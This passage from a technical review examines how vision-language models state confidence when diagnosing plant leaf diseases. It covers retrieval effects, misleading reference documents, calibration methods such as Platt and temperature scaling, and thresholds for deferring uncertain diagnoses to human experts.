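Roy and colleagues do not report stated confidence or any measure of calibration. To keep the overconfidence gap from widening, Sonnet's mean confidence could rise by at most 19 points on familiar collections and would have to fall by about seven points on held-out photographs where the search finds no correct match. To lower its confidence on those photographs, the model would have to detect that none of the four references fits.

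### Apple leaves before and after retrieval

*Orchestrator-Agent Trust* (Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) did record confidence, though on a much easier task. The task was to classify 800 photographs of apple leaves as healthy, black rot, rust or scab. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each gave a diagnosis, a reason and a confidence. A third model, OpenAI's o3-mini, acted as the orchestrator and made the final decision after reading both responses, without seeing the photograph.

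The researchers tested three configurations on the same 160 photographs. In the first, the two VLMs ran zero-shot. In the second, both had been fine-tuned on 512 labelled photographs. The third used the original VLMs with retrieval. A CLIP model found the most similar reference images, and the orchestrator prompted each VLM to reconsider its answer given those images' labels.

| Configuration | GPT-4o: confidence / accuracy | Orchestrator: confidence / accuracy |
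|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.874 / 56.9% | 0.917 / 48.1% |
| Retrieval and a second answer | 0.890 / 87.5% | 0.916 / 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning, no retrieval | 0.926 / 98.1% | 0.941 / 97.5% |

With retrieval, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 31 points and its mean confidence by less than two, so its overconfidence gap fell from 0.31 to 0.01. Qwen's accuracy rose from 45.0% to 73.1% while its confidence fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.916, leaving a gap of 0.19. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o slightly underconfident. In each case, confidence hardly changed while accuracy rose towards or past it. With retrieval, GPT-4o looks well calibrated mainly because its usual confidence of nearly 0.9 happens to match its new accuracy. That accuracy was measured on 160 photographs, so it is uncertain by about five points either way.

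The third configuration doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because every photograph also got a second answer. The system was supposed to request one only when its measures of trust were low, but they were low every time. Roumeliotis and colleagues also don't report how often the retrieved labels alone would have given the right diagnosis. With only four classes, the references may account for most of the correct diagnoses. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the orchestrator in all three configurations. The advertised improvement of 77.94% is relative to the orchestrator's zero-shot score and amounts to 37.5 percentage points.

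The measures of trust came from the zero-shot models' answers on the 512 training photographs, before any retrieval:

| Measure | What it captures | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Distance between confidence and accuracy | 0.293 | 0.453 |
| Overconfidence ratio | Share of high-confidence answers that are wrong | 0.416 | 0.508 |
| Confidence gap | Mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong | 0.030 | 0.009 |
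| Confidence–correctness correlation | How closely confidence follows correctness | 0.361 | 0.126 |

Two of these need correcting. Roumeliotis and colleagues define high confidence as above 0.9, but they counted all 512 answers of both models as high-confidence, even though GPT-4o averaged 0.877. The overconfidence ratio is therefore the error rate. They also define "CG" as a consistency gap, the share of images on which a model changes its answer when the prompt changes, but the figures they report as CG are the confidence gap in the table. The confidence gap is tiny for both models, so neither model's confidence did much to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The paper gives no ECE for the answers after retrieval.

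Retrieval also led to some new mistakes. GPT-4o abandoned a right answer on three photographs. On another 20, it kept its first answer against the system's advice, and 17 of those answers were wrong. Together, these mistakes account for all 20 of its final errors. The corresponding counts for Qwen can't all be correct, since they imply at least 64 errors, while its accuracy implies 43.

### False text beside a clear image

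Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, measured how heavily four open VLMs weigh references against the image. They asked the models about everyday photographs, for example what colour a bus was, and supplied short documents that were right or wrong. Each wrong document was a copy of the right one with only the answer changed, such as "red" to "orange".

Their benchmark for sensible weighing comes from Bayes' rule. If two independent pieces of evidence bear on a choice between two answers, their log-odds should simply add up. Basavaraj and Chandel measured how far the image alone shifted the model's log-odds (x_image) and how far a false document alone did (x_text). They then fitted the shift y that both produced together:

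y = w_image × x_image + w_text × x_text

An ideal observer gives the image and the text a weight of 1 each. Suppose the image alone favours frogeye over Phyllosticta by 9 to 1, and the text alone favours Phyllosticta by 4 to 1. The ideal observer then favours frogeye by 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. The probability is 58% with the weights measured for LLaVA-1.6 and 76% with those for InternVL3.

| Model | Weight of image | Weight of text | Accuracy, right document only | With 5 false documents added | With 20 added |
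|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 92.7% | 69.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 94.2% | 58.4% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 93.9% | 54.4% | 28.1% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 92.5% | 38.1% | 20.2% |

Even InternVL3, which relied most on the image, lost almost half its accuracy when 20 false documents surrounded the right one. False documents can also mislead larger commercial models. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.8% of 500 questions correctly when given a true document and 60.2% when the document contradicted the image.

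Some answers matched a false document even though the model did not rely on its text. Basavaraj and Chandel paired questions so that the image showed A and the text claimed B in one, while the image showed B and the text claimed A in the other. In 28% to 41% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, regardless of which source supported it. Similarly, a model that often answers "frogeye" could seem to follow a "frogeye" reference when it would have given that answer anyway.

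These documents are also harder for a model to reject than a reference image, because they contain a false claim about the photograph itself. The label of a retrieved leaf applies only to that leaf, so a model can reject the reference if the two leaves look different.

The study doesn't measure how the documents changed the models' confidence. The "Δ confidence" column in one of its tables gives the change in accuracy from answering each question with and without documents and keeping the more confident answer. When one document contradicted the image, this rule raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points, while always keeping the answer given without documents raised it by 19 to 44. So the models must often have been more confident in a wrong answer taken from the text than in the right answer they gave from the image. When the document was right and the image was heavily blurred, ignoring the document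 lowered accuracy by about 50 points, while keeping the more confident answer lowered it by only three to nine.

Models were poorly calibrated when the evidence was bad, with expected calibration error (ECE) ranging from 0.156 for Qwen2-VL to 0.303 for LLaVA-1.6. These values were calculated from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, not from stated confidence. They don't show how much of the error the bad evidence caused without matching values for the clean questions.

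### Searching and checking

In text models, searching for information can raise confidence even when the answer stays wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, ACL 2026) compared two kinds of tool. Evidence tools, such as web search, bring in outside information. Verification tools, such as a program that runs code, return a definite result or an error message. The main comparison used a small text model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows its mean stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

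| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

Search also raised the model's accuracy on Natural Questions, from 15.5% to 43.1% after training. But its confidence rose on the questions it still got wrong. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant and never signals that the answer is wrong, whereas faulty code often produces an error.

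That explanation is plausible but untested. All the search questions were about facts and all the code questions were about mathematics, so the difference could come partly from the subject. The study did not test image classification, but a search for similar leaves fits the description of an evidence tool because it returns four entries whether or not the memory contains the disease, and it gives no error message after a miss.

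Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, varied the retrieved material more directly, again with text questions. They gave two small models one passage that contained the answer, then added two unhelpful passages. The added passages raised the models' average stated confidence when they were on a related topic or had nothing to do with the question. Passages that supported a wrong answer barely changed confidence, but they damaged calibration the most. If VLMs react to leaf references in the same way, a miss could raise confidence while lowering accuracy. However, the models in *NOVA* always had the right passage as well, so the study did not test a true miss.

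### Agreement as a second confidence

The retrieved labels can also provide a confidence that doesn't depend on what the model states. Roumeliotis and colleagues compute one by letting each reference vote for its label, weighted by its similarity s to the photograph:

confidence in a disease = sum of s over references with that disease / sum of s over all references

If three retrieved references are labeled frogeye, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and one is labeled Phyllosticta, with a similarity of 0.7, the confidence in frogeye is 2.5 / 3.2 = 0.78. Without the similarity weights, it would be 0.75. A grower could compare this number with the model's answer and be more careful when the two conflict.

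The comparison is useful only if the model and the vote make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on half of the photographs, independently of the other, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of four other diseases. They will then agree on 31% of the photographs, and 80% of the shared answers will be right. If instead both give the same lookalike disease whenever they are wrong, they will agree on half of the photographs, but only half of the shared answers will be right, no more than for the model alone. Such shared mistakes are most likely between lookalike classes.

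The model should also answer before it sees the retrieved labels. Otherwise it may just follow them, and its agreement with the vote would add no evidence. In MACE, the answer and the vote would not be fully independent even then, because the search relied on descriptions that Sonnet wrote. If Sonnet mistook dark specks for grey fuzz, the error could affect both its answer and the references. A search based on image embeddings would avoid this source of shared error.

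A raw vote share isn't a calibrated probability. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, compared nine simple classifiers on embeddings of images, text and sound, including photographs of bird species and dog breeds. One classifier, which let the five nearest labelled examples vote, had the second-best average rank on expected calibration error (ECE) but the second-worst on log loss. When all five neighbours agreed, it gave their class a probability of 1.0 and every other class zero, so each unanimous mistake incurred a huge log-loss penalty. The researchers call the 1.0 an artefact of voting.

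There is better evidence that retrieved examples can help rank answers. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) scored a CLIP-style model's answers by comparing each with the captions of similar images. On pet breeds, the share of wrong answers among those accepted, averaged over all coverages, fell from 0.169 without retrieved examples to 0.114 with examples from a large general collection, and to 0.076 with examples from the pet dataset. With only flower photographs as examples, it rose to 0.228, which is worse than using no examples. How well reference-based confidence works therefore depends on whether the collection covers the classes in question.

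### Near-copies in the memory

Photographers often take several pictures of one leaf, as they did for PlantVillage. If three of these pictures are in the memory and a fourth is the test photograph, the search will find all three and their labels will agree. The vote then counts one leaf three times, though it looks like three independent cases. It will usually be right, because all four pictures show the same leaf. If the leaf was mislabeled, the test label is probably wrong in the same way, so the vote will still be scored as correct.

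Near-copies of test photographs in the memory inflate both accuracy and the apparent value of agreement among the retrieved labels. Suppose these labels are unanimous for 60 test photographs. The vote is right on all 40 that have a near-copy in the memory and on 12 of the 20 that don't. A unanimous vote then appears to be right 87% of the time (52 of 60), but for a farmer's new photograph, which has no near-copy in the memory, the figure is 60%.

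Using two separately published collections doesn't rule this out. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) compared the pixels of images in several grape collections and found all of PlantVillage's grape images in another collection, New Plant Diseases. Classifiers trained on one did almost perfectly on the other, partly because the two collections share photographs. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a plant-health model, lists the treatment of duplicates among the reasons accuracies from different plant datasets can't be compared directly.

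Roy and colleagues removed near-copies, meaning images of the same disease with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. This does not remove every shared clue, because pictures from one collection may still share a camera, a background or a stage of disease. Sonnet did best when the memory included images from the photograph's own collection. Much of that advantage came from having more references for the true disease, but some remained when other collections also included the true disease.

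### What the votes in MACE show

MACE provides a partial test of label agreement, because Roy and colleagues also let the retrieved labels decide the diagnosis by themselves.

| How the labels decide | Familiar collections | Held-out collections |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the four retrieved labels | 52.6% | 41.5% |
| The same, weighted by search score | 55.7% | 44.5% |
| Label of the nearest image, by CLIP-style embedding | 54.7% | 37.7% |
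| Label of the nearest image, by DINOv2 embedding | 52.5% | 38.2% |

On familiar collections, all four rules beat Sonnet without references, which got 42.8% right. The weighted vote matched Sonnet with the retrieved labels at 55.8%, so there is no sign that seeing the photograph helped Sonnet improve on the vote. On held-out collections, every rule did worse than Sonnet without references, which got 50.7% right. Sonnet with the retrieved labels got 54.8% right.

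The accuracy of the majority vote depends more on the source of the photographs than the averages suggest. For the seven Bugwood crops, the vote was right on 54% of the familiar photographs and 35% of the held-out ones. For rice, mango and tomato, accuracy was higher on the held-out photographs, at 57% compared with 48%. If the four labels agreed as often on the Bugwood photographs as on the familiar ones, a vote share calibrated on the familiar photographs would be about 19 points too high on the Bugwood ones.

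A hit doesn't guarantee a correct vote either. The vote can be correct only on a hit, when the true disease is among the references, and about two thirds of the Bugwood photographs were hits. On roughly three in ten of all the photographs, the true disease was among the references but did not win the vote.

One result supports using agreement among references as a signal. Even without references, Sonnet was more accurate on photographs for which the search found more references with the true disease, so the search results give some indication of which photographs are hard. A grower doesn't know the true disease, however, and can only count how many labels agree. Roy and colleagues report the overall accuracy of the votes but not their accuracy when two, three or four labels agree, so the reliability of a unanimous vote on look-alike diseases is still unknown.

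## Correcting confidence and deciding when to defer

A few hundred labelled photographs are enough to correct a model's stated confidence after it has answered. The correction replaces each confidence value with one closer to the model's actual accuracy on answers given that value. It doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so if confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones before, it still won't. Improving the ranking requires extra information, such as more samples, new training or a second model.

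### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained classifier's class scores, z, by the same number T before the classifier turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides the classifier's scores by a positive number T before the softmax converts them to probabilities. If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together and the highest one falls. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The usual T is the one that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images that the classifier did not train on.

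A VLM that states a single number provides no such scores, so one has to convert the number into something similar. The log-odds of a stated confidence c are

L = ln(c / (1 − c))

They are 0 at a confidence of 0.50, 1.39 at 0.80 and 2.94 at 0.95. A confidence of 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so it needs a cap, for example at 0.99. Temperature scaling divides L by T. Platt scaling multiplies L by one number, a, and adds another, b, before converting the result back into a confidence:

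corrected c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × L + b)))

For the 100 leaves, Platt scaling with a = 0.54 and b = −0.75 changes a confidence of 0.95 to 0.70 and one of 0.80 to 0.50, matching the model's accuracy at each level. As in the earlier comparison, this brings the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.23 but leaves the AUROC at 0.604.

Temperature scaling can't achieve this with a single temperature T. The best T is about 4.4, which gives 0.66 and 0.58 and leaves an ECE of 0.06. Dividing positive log-odds by T leaves them positive, so a confidence above 0.50 always stays above 0.50. This is a serious limit for look-alike classes, where accuracy is often under 50%. A classifier with a score for each of 25 diseases doesn't have this problem, because its highest probability can fall almost to 1/25.

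The ECE of 0 applies only to the leaves used to fit the correction. The model was right in 35 of the 50 answers it gave with 0.95 confidence, so the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on such answers runs from 56% to 81%. The corrected value of 0.70 could therefore be more than ten points off for new leaves.

Because VLMs use only a few distinct confidence values, a lookup table that replaces each common value with its measured accuracy also works. Isotonic regression builds such a table while ensuring that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value.

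### Scaling compared with prompting

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) compares scaling with better prompts, using eight open VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters and three sets of questions about radiology images. When confidence was measured by agreement among 20 samples, every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were not consistently better calibrated.

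For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as yes/no questions. The most helpful prompt, which asked for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, only lowered the average ECE to 0.356 on open questions. The comparison somewhat favours scaling, because it was fitted to labelled questions from the same sets, while the prompts used no labels.

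The error remaining after scaling looks larger, at about 0.10, on a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin. Part of this is probably chance variation.

Platt scaling left every AUROC unchanged, as it must. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, h, which estimates whether an answer is based on the image. The model answers the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy, and the score compares how the two sets of answers vary. The correction then uses both numbers:

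corrected c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b × h + d)))

This formula uses the confidence itself instead of its log-odds. The choice matters most for values outside the range of the fitted data. When fitted to the 100 leaves without h, the version with raw confidence changes a stated confidence of 0.99 to 0.75, while the version with log-odds changes it to 0.85, and there is no way to tell from these leaves which is right.

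The hallucination score raised AUROC by an average of 0.053 across the eight models. The gain was largest for stated confidence on open questions, at 0.101, while results on closed questions were mixed. Calibration was about as good as with ordinary scaling.

The 20 extra answers per question may not be worth the extra computation, however, since agreement among repeated answers is already a confidence score. On open questions, agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.764 for InternVL3-8B and 0.706 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Stated confidence combined with the hallucination score did no better, at 0.742 and 0.703. The combination was clearly better only for Qwen3-VL-8B, at 0.771 against 0.643.

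### Grape leaves from new vineyards

Temperature scaling has also worked on trained leaf classifiers. In *Confidence and uncertainty aware deep learning for reliable grape leaf disease diagnosis*, Ergün, Okumus and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers on a public collection of grape leaves and tested them on 500 photographs they had taken in vineyards in the Black Sea region of Türkiye. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.287 to 0.038 for one classifier and from 0.312 to 0.042 for the other.

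The best configuration was right about 74% of the time. An overconfident classifier's ECE can't exceed its error rate, so ECEs near 0.3 mean the uncorrected classifiers gave almost every photograph a confidence close to 1.0. After scaling, hardly any measurable calibration error remained, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 on 500 photographs.

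Ergün and colleagues chose the temperature without using the vineyard photographs, and the correction still worked on them despite the new region and phone. It could easily have been too weak, since classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on images like those they trained on. But the vineyard test only involved telling healthy leaves from diseased ones, so it doesn't show that the same correction would work for telling one grape disease from another.

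### Changing the prompt or the model

Other methods try to get a better confidence score from the model in the first place. The table lists four of them and the images researchers tested them on.

| Method | Test | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage visual prompt | Mathematics, games, science and algorithm problems with pictures | 0.467 to 0.424 (7B model), 0.431 to 0.365 (72B model) |
| Training with perturbed images | Questions about objects in everyday photographs | Reductions of 0.006 to 0.150 |
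| Separate visual and reasoning confidence (VL-Calibration) | Ten sets of questions, many of them mathematical | 0.432 to 0.116 (4B model) |
| Expert confidence labels (AgriChain) | Leaf photographs, 33 diseases and healthy leaves | Not measured |

Xuan and colleagues' two-stage prompt has the model rate its description of the image before answering, but much of the gain may come from simply having a second turn. When the researchers instead asked for the answer first and the confidence in a second prompt, the ECE fell to 0.436 for the smaller model and 0.402 for the larger one. This simpler method did better than the two-stage prompt on the games. With both methods, the ECE stayed many times higher than the 0.04 that scaling reached on medical questions.

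Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, trained models to state lower confidence when the relevant object is hard to see. Their software finds the object that a question refers to, outlines it and adds noise to that area only. The amount of noise depends on the confidence c, in percent, that the model should learn to state:

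noise steps = maximum steps × (1 − c / 100)

The object is untouched when the target confidence, c, is 100% and has the most noise when c is 0%. The model first learns to state c for each picture. A second round of training teaches it to prefer c to 100 − c, for example 80% over 20%. Adding noise to the whole picture instead did not improve calibration.

ECE fell for all four models on all five sets of questions, but often only slightly. For Qwen2-VL, it was still between 0.39 and 0.42 after training. The older Qwen-VL's Brier score on questions about object attributes improved from 0.473 to 0.278, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by always stating 50% confidence.

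The method has a deeper problem with look-alike classes because its training labels measure how visible an object is, not how often the model identifies it correctly. A sharp, close photograph of Phyllosticta leaf spot would be labeled 100% even if the model always mistakes it for frogeye leaf spot. Zhao and colleagues did not test medical or scientific images.

VL-Calibration is closer to what look-alike classes require. The model states one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value:

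combined confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

A model could be 0.90 confident that a leaf has round spots with grey centres but only 0.30 confident that these mean frogeye. The combined confidence would be 0.45, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary average. If the two values were independent probabilities, the chance that both steps were right would be 0.27. The formula alone therefore doesn't calibrate the result, and training has to do that. The 8-billion-parameter version reached an ECE of 0.081, though its confidence may still depend little on its reasoning.

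Researchers tried only one of these methods on leaf diseases, and it has no calibration result. For *AgriChain*, Mahmood, Yu and Anwer (2026) collected about 11,000 leaf photographs. GPT-4o drafted an explanation of each diagnosis, and an agricultural engineer corrected it and rated the confidence high, medium or low. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to give the disease, the confidence and the explanation. Its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 73.1%, compared with 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

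Mahmood and colleagues call the confidence labels calibrated but don't report how often the model was right at each level. The labels describe how sure the engineer was, which could differ from how often a small VLM is right. The experts had also excluded photographs with ambiguous or overlapping symptoms, so the model had few chances to learn when to state low confidence. The accuracy also calls for some caution, because the F1 score weighted by class size is 0.655 and the unweighted score is 0.466. The two would be nearly equal if the test set had about 30 images per class, as the paper describes.

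### Choosing what to pass on

Selective prediction means accepting answers above a confidence threshold and sending the rest to a person. If a check costs h and acting on a wrong diagnosis costs E, accepting an answer is cheaper when

(1 − c) × E < h, or c > 1 − h / E

Suppose an expert check costs €5 and always finds the right diagnosis, while a wrong diagnosis costs €50. The threshold is then 0.90. With the original confidence values for the 100 leaves, a grower would accept the 50 answers at 0.95. Fifteen of these are wrong, which would cost €750. The corrected values of 0.70 and 0.50 leave the ranking unchanged, but both are below the threshold, so the grower would send every photograph to the expert. Checking the 50 answers that were at 0.95 would cost €250 instead of €750.

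*CropCop* shows how well selective prediction can work with an accurate classifier. Its compact version, designed for phones, classified 16,363 test photographs into 120 plant-health classes with 98.46% accuracy, making 252 mistakes. The researchers chose thresholds on separate validation images and applied them to the test images. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Share accepted | Photographs to check | Mistakes among them | Mistakes accepted |
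|---|---|---|---|
| 97.9% | 344 | 157 | 95 |
| 94.8% | 848 | 201 | 51 |
| 89.9% | 1,653 | 205 | 47 |
| 79.7% | 3,318 | 210 | 42 |

A person who checked about one photograph in 20 would see 80% of the mistakes. Checking 3,318 photographs instead of 848 would reveal only nine more mistakes, because most of the remaining wrong answers had high confidence. Of the classifier's 252 wrong answers, 82 had a confidence above 0.95.

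These results come from photographs with the same source as the training images. A simple model that used only the border and framing of each picture identified the right class 23.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for guessing, so part of the classifier's accuracy may depend on clues that would be missing from photographs taken at a new farm. The researchers removed known duplicates between the training and test sets but did not test on new farms or cameras.

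VLMs on look-alike classes start from a much worse position, as Gemma-3's small gain on the tissue images showed.

### How many labels a guarantee needs

Someone who accepts answers without checking them will want a limit on how many are wrong. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested five open VLMs on three sets of questions about medical images, looking for thresholds that keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20% with 95% certainty.

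A threshold chosen without labels was unreliable. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.80 from either of two probes led to more than 20% of the accepted answers being wrong in 12 of 28 cases. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the error limit on the labelled questions was no safer. It exceeded the limit on new questions in 409 of 778 cases. This rule favours thresholds that did well on the labelled questions partly by luck.

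The researchers calculated how high the true error rate might plausibly be at each of 100 candidate thresholds, and accepted a threshold only if that upper bound was within the limit. With the accepted thresholds, the error rate exceeded the limit in one of 210 cases.

Guaranteeing a limit on the error rate among accepted answers requires many labelled images. In a binomial calculation with 100 candidate thresholds, a 20% limit requires at least 35 accepted labelled answers, and a 5% limit at least 149, even if all of them are right. If 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, showing that the true error rate is below 20% takes about 170 of them. If only the most confident fifth of a model's answers are that accurate, this requires about 850 labelled images.

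The results for medical images are of similar magnitude. For the five models together, 250 or fewer labelled questions were never enough for a guarantee. With 1,000 labelled questions about radiology images, the probe that Khanmohammadi and colleagues had trained with black images could accept 6.8% of the answers. When they used half of the labels to retrain the probe and the other half to set the threshold, it could accept 37.6%. With 2,500 labelled questions about pathology images, the probe could accept 11.4% of the answers with retraining and none without it.

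Labels are sometimes more useful for setting the threshold than for retraining. With 500 labelled radiology questions, Qwen3-VL-8B could accept 48.7% of its answers when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when half were used for retraining. Its probe was already good, so the labels were more useful for proving the error rate.

Stated confidence, which the models gave by rating their answers from 0 to 100, did worst. The researchers found no threshold for the five models together that met the 20% limit on any of the three sets, even with all the labels available (over 10,000 questions on the largest set). No confidence score met a 5% limit, either for the models together or for any single model.

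Here also, several photographs of one plant provide less evidence than photographs of the same number of separate plants. The radiology set similarly has about 12 questions per image. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated images instead of questions as the independent units, the share the retrained probe could accept fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and the original probe could accept nothing.

### A VLM as a second opinion

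A grower could also let a trained classifier handle the easy photographs and use a VLM when the classifier is unsure. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* tested a version of this on 252 PlantDoc photographs. Two trained classifiers, ConvNeXt-Tiny and EfficientNet-B3, each listed their three most likely classes with confidence values. The VLM, Gemma 4 E4B, then made the final diagnosis from the photograph and both lists. The resulting 68.5% accuracy therefore measures the combined system.

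| Highest classifier confidence | Photographs | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Gemma with both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 110 | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 94 | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Below 0.5 | 48 | 35.4% | 41.7% |

Gemma was ahead only where the classifiers were least confident, as one would hope, but its lead of 6.3 points there is three photographs out of 48 and could easily be chance. Gemma's accuracy of 68.5% leaves out replies that the software could not read. Over all 252 photographs, Gemma was right on 163 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on 161.

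On 80 photographs, exactly one of the two classifiers was right, so choosing well between them could have improved accuracy a lot. The published counts imply that Gemma diagnosed 48 of these correctly, compared with 46 if it had always trusted ConvNeXt-Tiny. When Gemma named a disease that neither classifier had proposed, it was right in only 3 of 22 cases. Qwen3.5 4B, which the researchers tested in the same role, was right in 3 of 17. The researchers recommend letting the VLM choose only among the classifiers' candidates.

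The system looks more useful for deciding when to defer. Gemma and both classifiers agreed on 138 photographs, and 81.2% of those answers were right. Accepting answers when either classifier's confidence was at least 0.8 gave almost the same accuracy but covered only 110 photographs. However, Gemma's input included the classifiers' predictions, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent diagnosis would be.

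The researchers repeated the test on photographs that a robot took of three tomato diseases. In the larger of two sets, the classifiers disagreed on 29 of 715 photographs. Gemma got 24 of these right, and ConvNeXt-Tiny got 20. Frames taken less than a second apart could be split between the training and test images, so the classifiers would probably disagree and make mistakes more often on photographs from a new field.

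### New crops, cameras, prompts and models

A correction works only while the model's accuracy at each stated value stays the same. Suppose the model from the leaf example is used on a new crop, where it still states 0.95 but is right 45% of the time. The corrected value of 0.70 is then 25 points too high, which is better than the uncorrected error of 50 points but still enough to mislead a grower. On new crops, a trained classifier also has to assign an unknown disease to one of the classes it learned, and a VLM that may choose only among the classifier's candidates can't fix this.

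New cameras can change accuracy in the same way. The grape-leaf result suggests that a temperature can still work after such a change. Byun and colleagues found that the correction with the hallucination score worked about equally well whichever of their three question sets they fitted it on, but all three contain radiology images. Guarantees are less robust than corrections. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that a new scanner, a different mix of cases or a new style of question invalidates the guarantee, and that the user then has to label new images and choose the threshold again.

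Changing the prompt can make a confidence correction harmful. In the apple-leaf test by Roumeliotis and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 57% to 88% when retrieved references were added to the prompt, while its confidence hardly changed. A correction fitted without references would lower the model's confidence to about 0.57, roughly 30 points too low once the prompt included them. Anyone who adds references or changes their number should therefore refit the correction.

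The same can happen with a new model version. On the satellite images in *EarthRecord*, Claude Sonnet 5.5's mean stated confidence was 0.71 on questions it answered correctly 96% of the time. The correction for the overconfident leaf model would lower this to 0.43 and more than double the gap between confidence and accuracy. None of the studies described here tested a fitted correction after a change of prompt or model version, so how large these errors usually are is unknown.

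Methods that train the model have to be repeated when a user switches to a newer one, which is possible only if the developer allows training. The two-stage prompt needs no labels and can be used with any VLM that can hold a conversation, but its small gain may not carry over beyond the two Qwen models that Xuan and colleagues tested.

The safeguard that takes the least work is to keep labelling a few photographs. By labelling 100 recent ones from separate plants, a grower's adviser can measure accuracy to within about ten percentage points and compare it with the mean corrected confidence. This would reveal the 30-point error in the apple example, but not a drift of five points.
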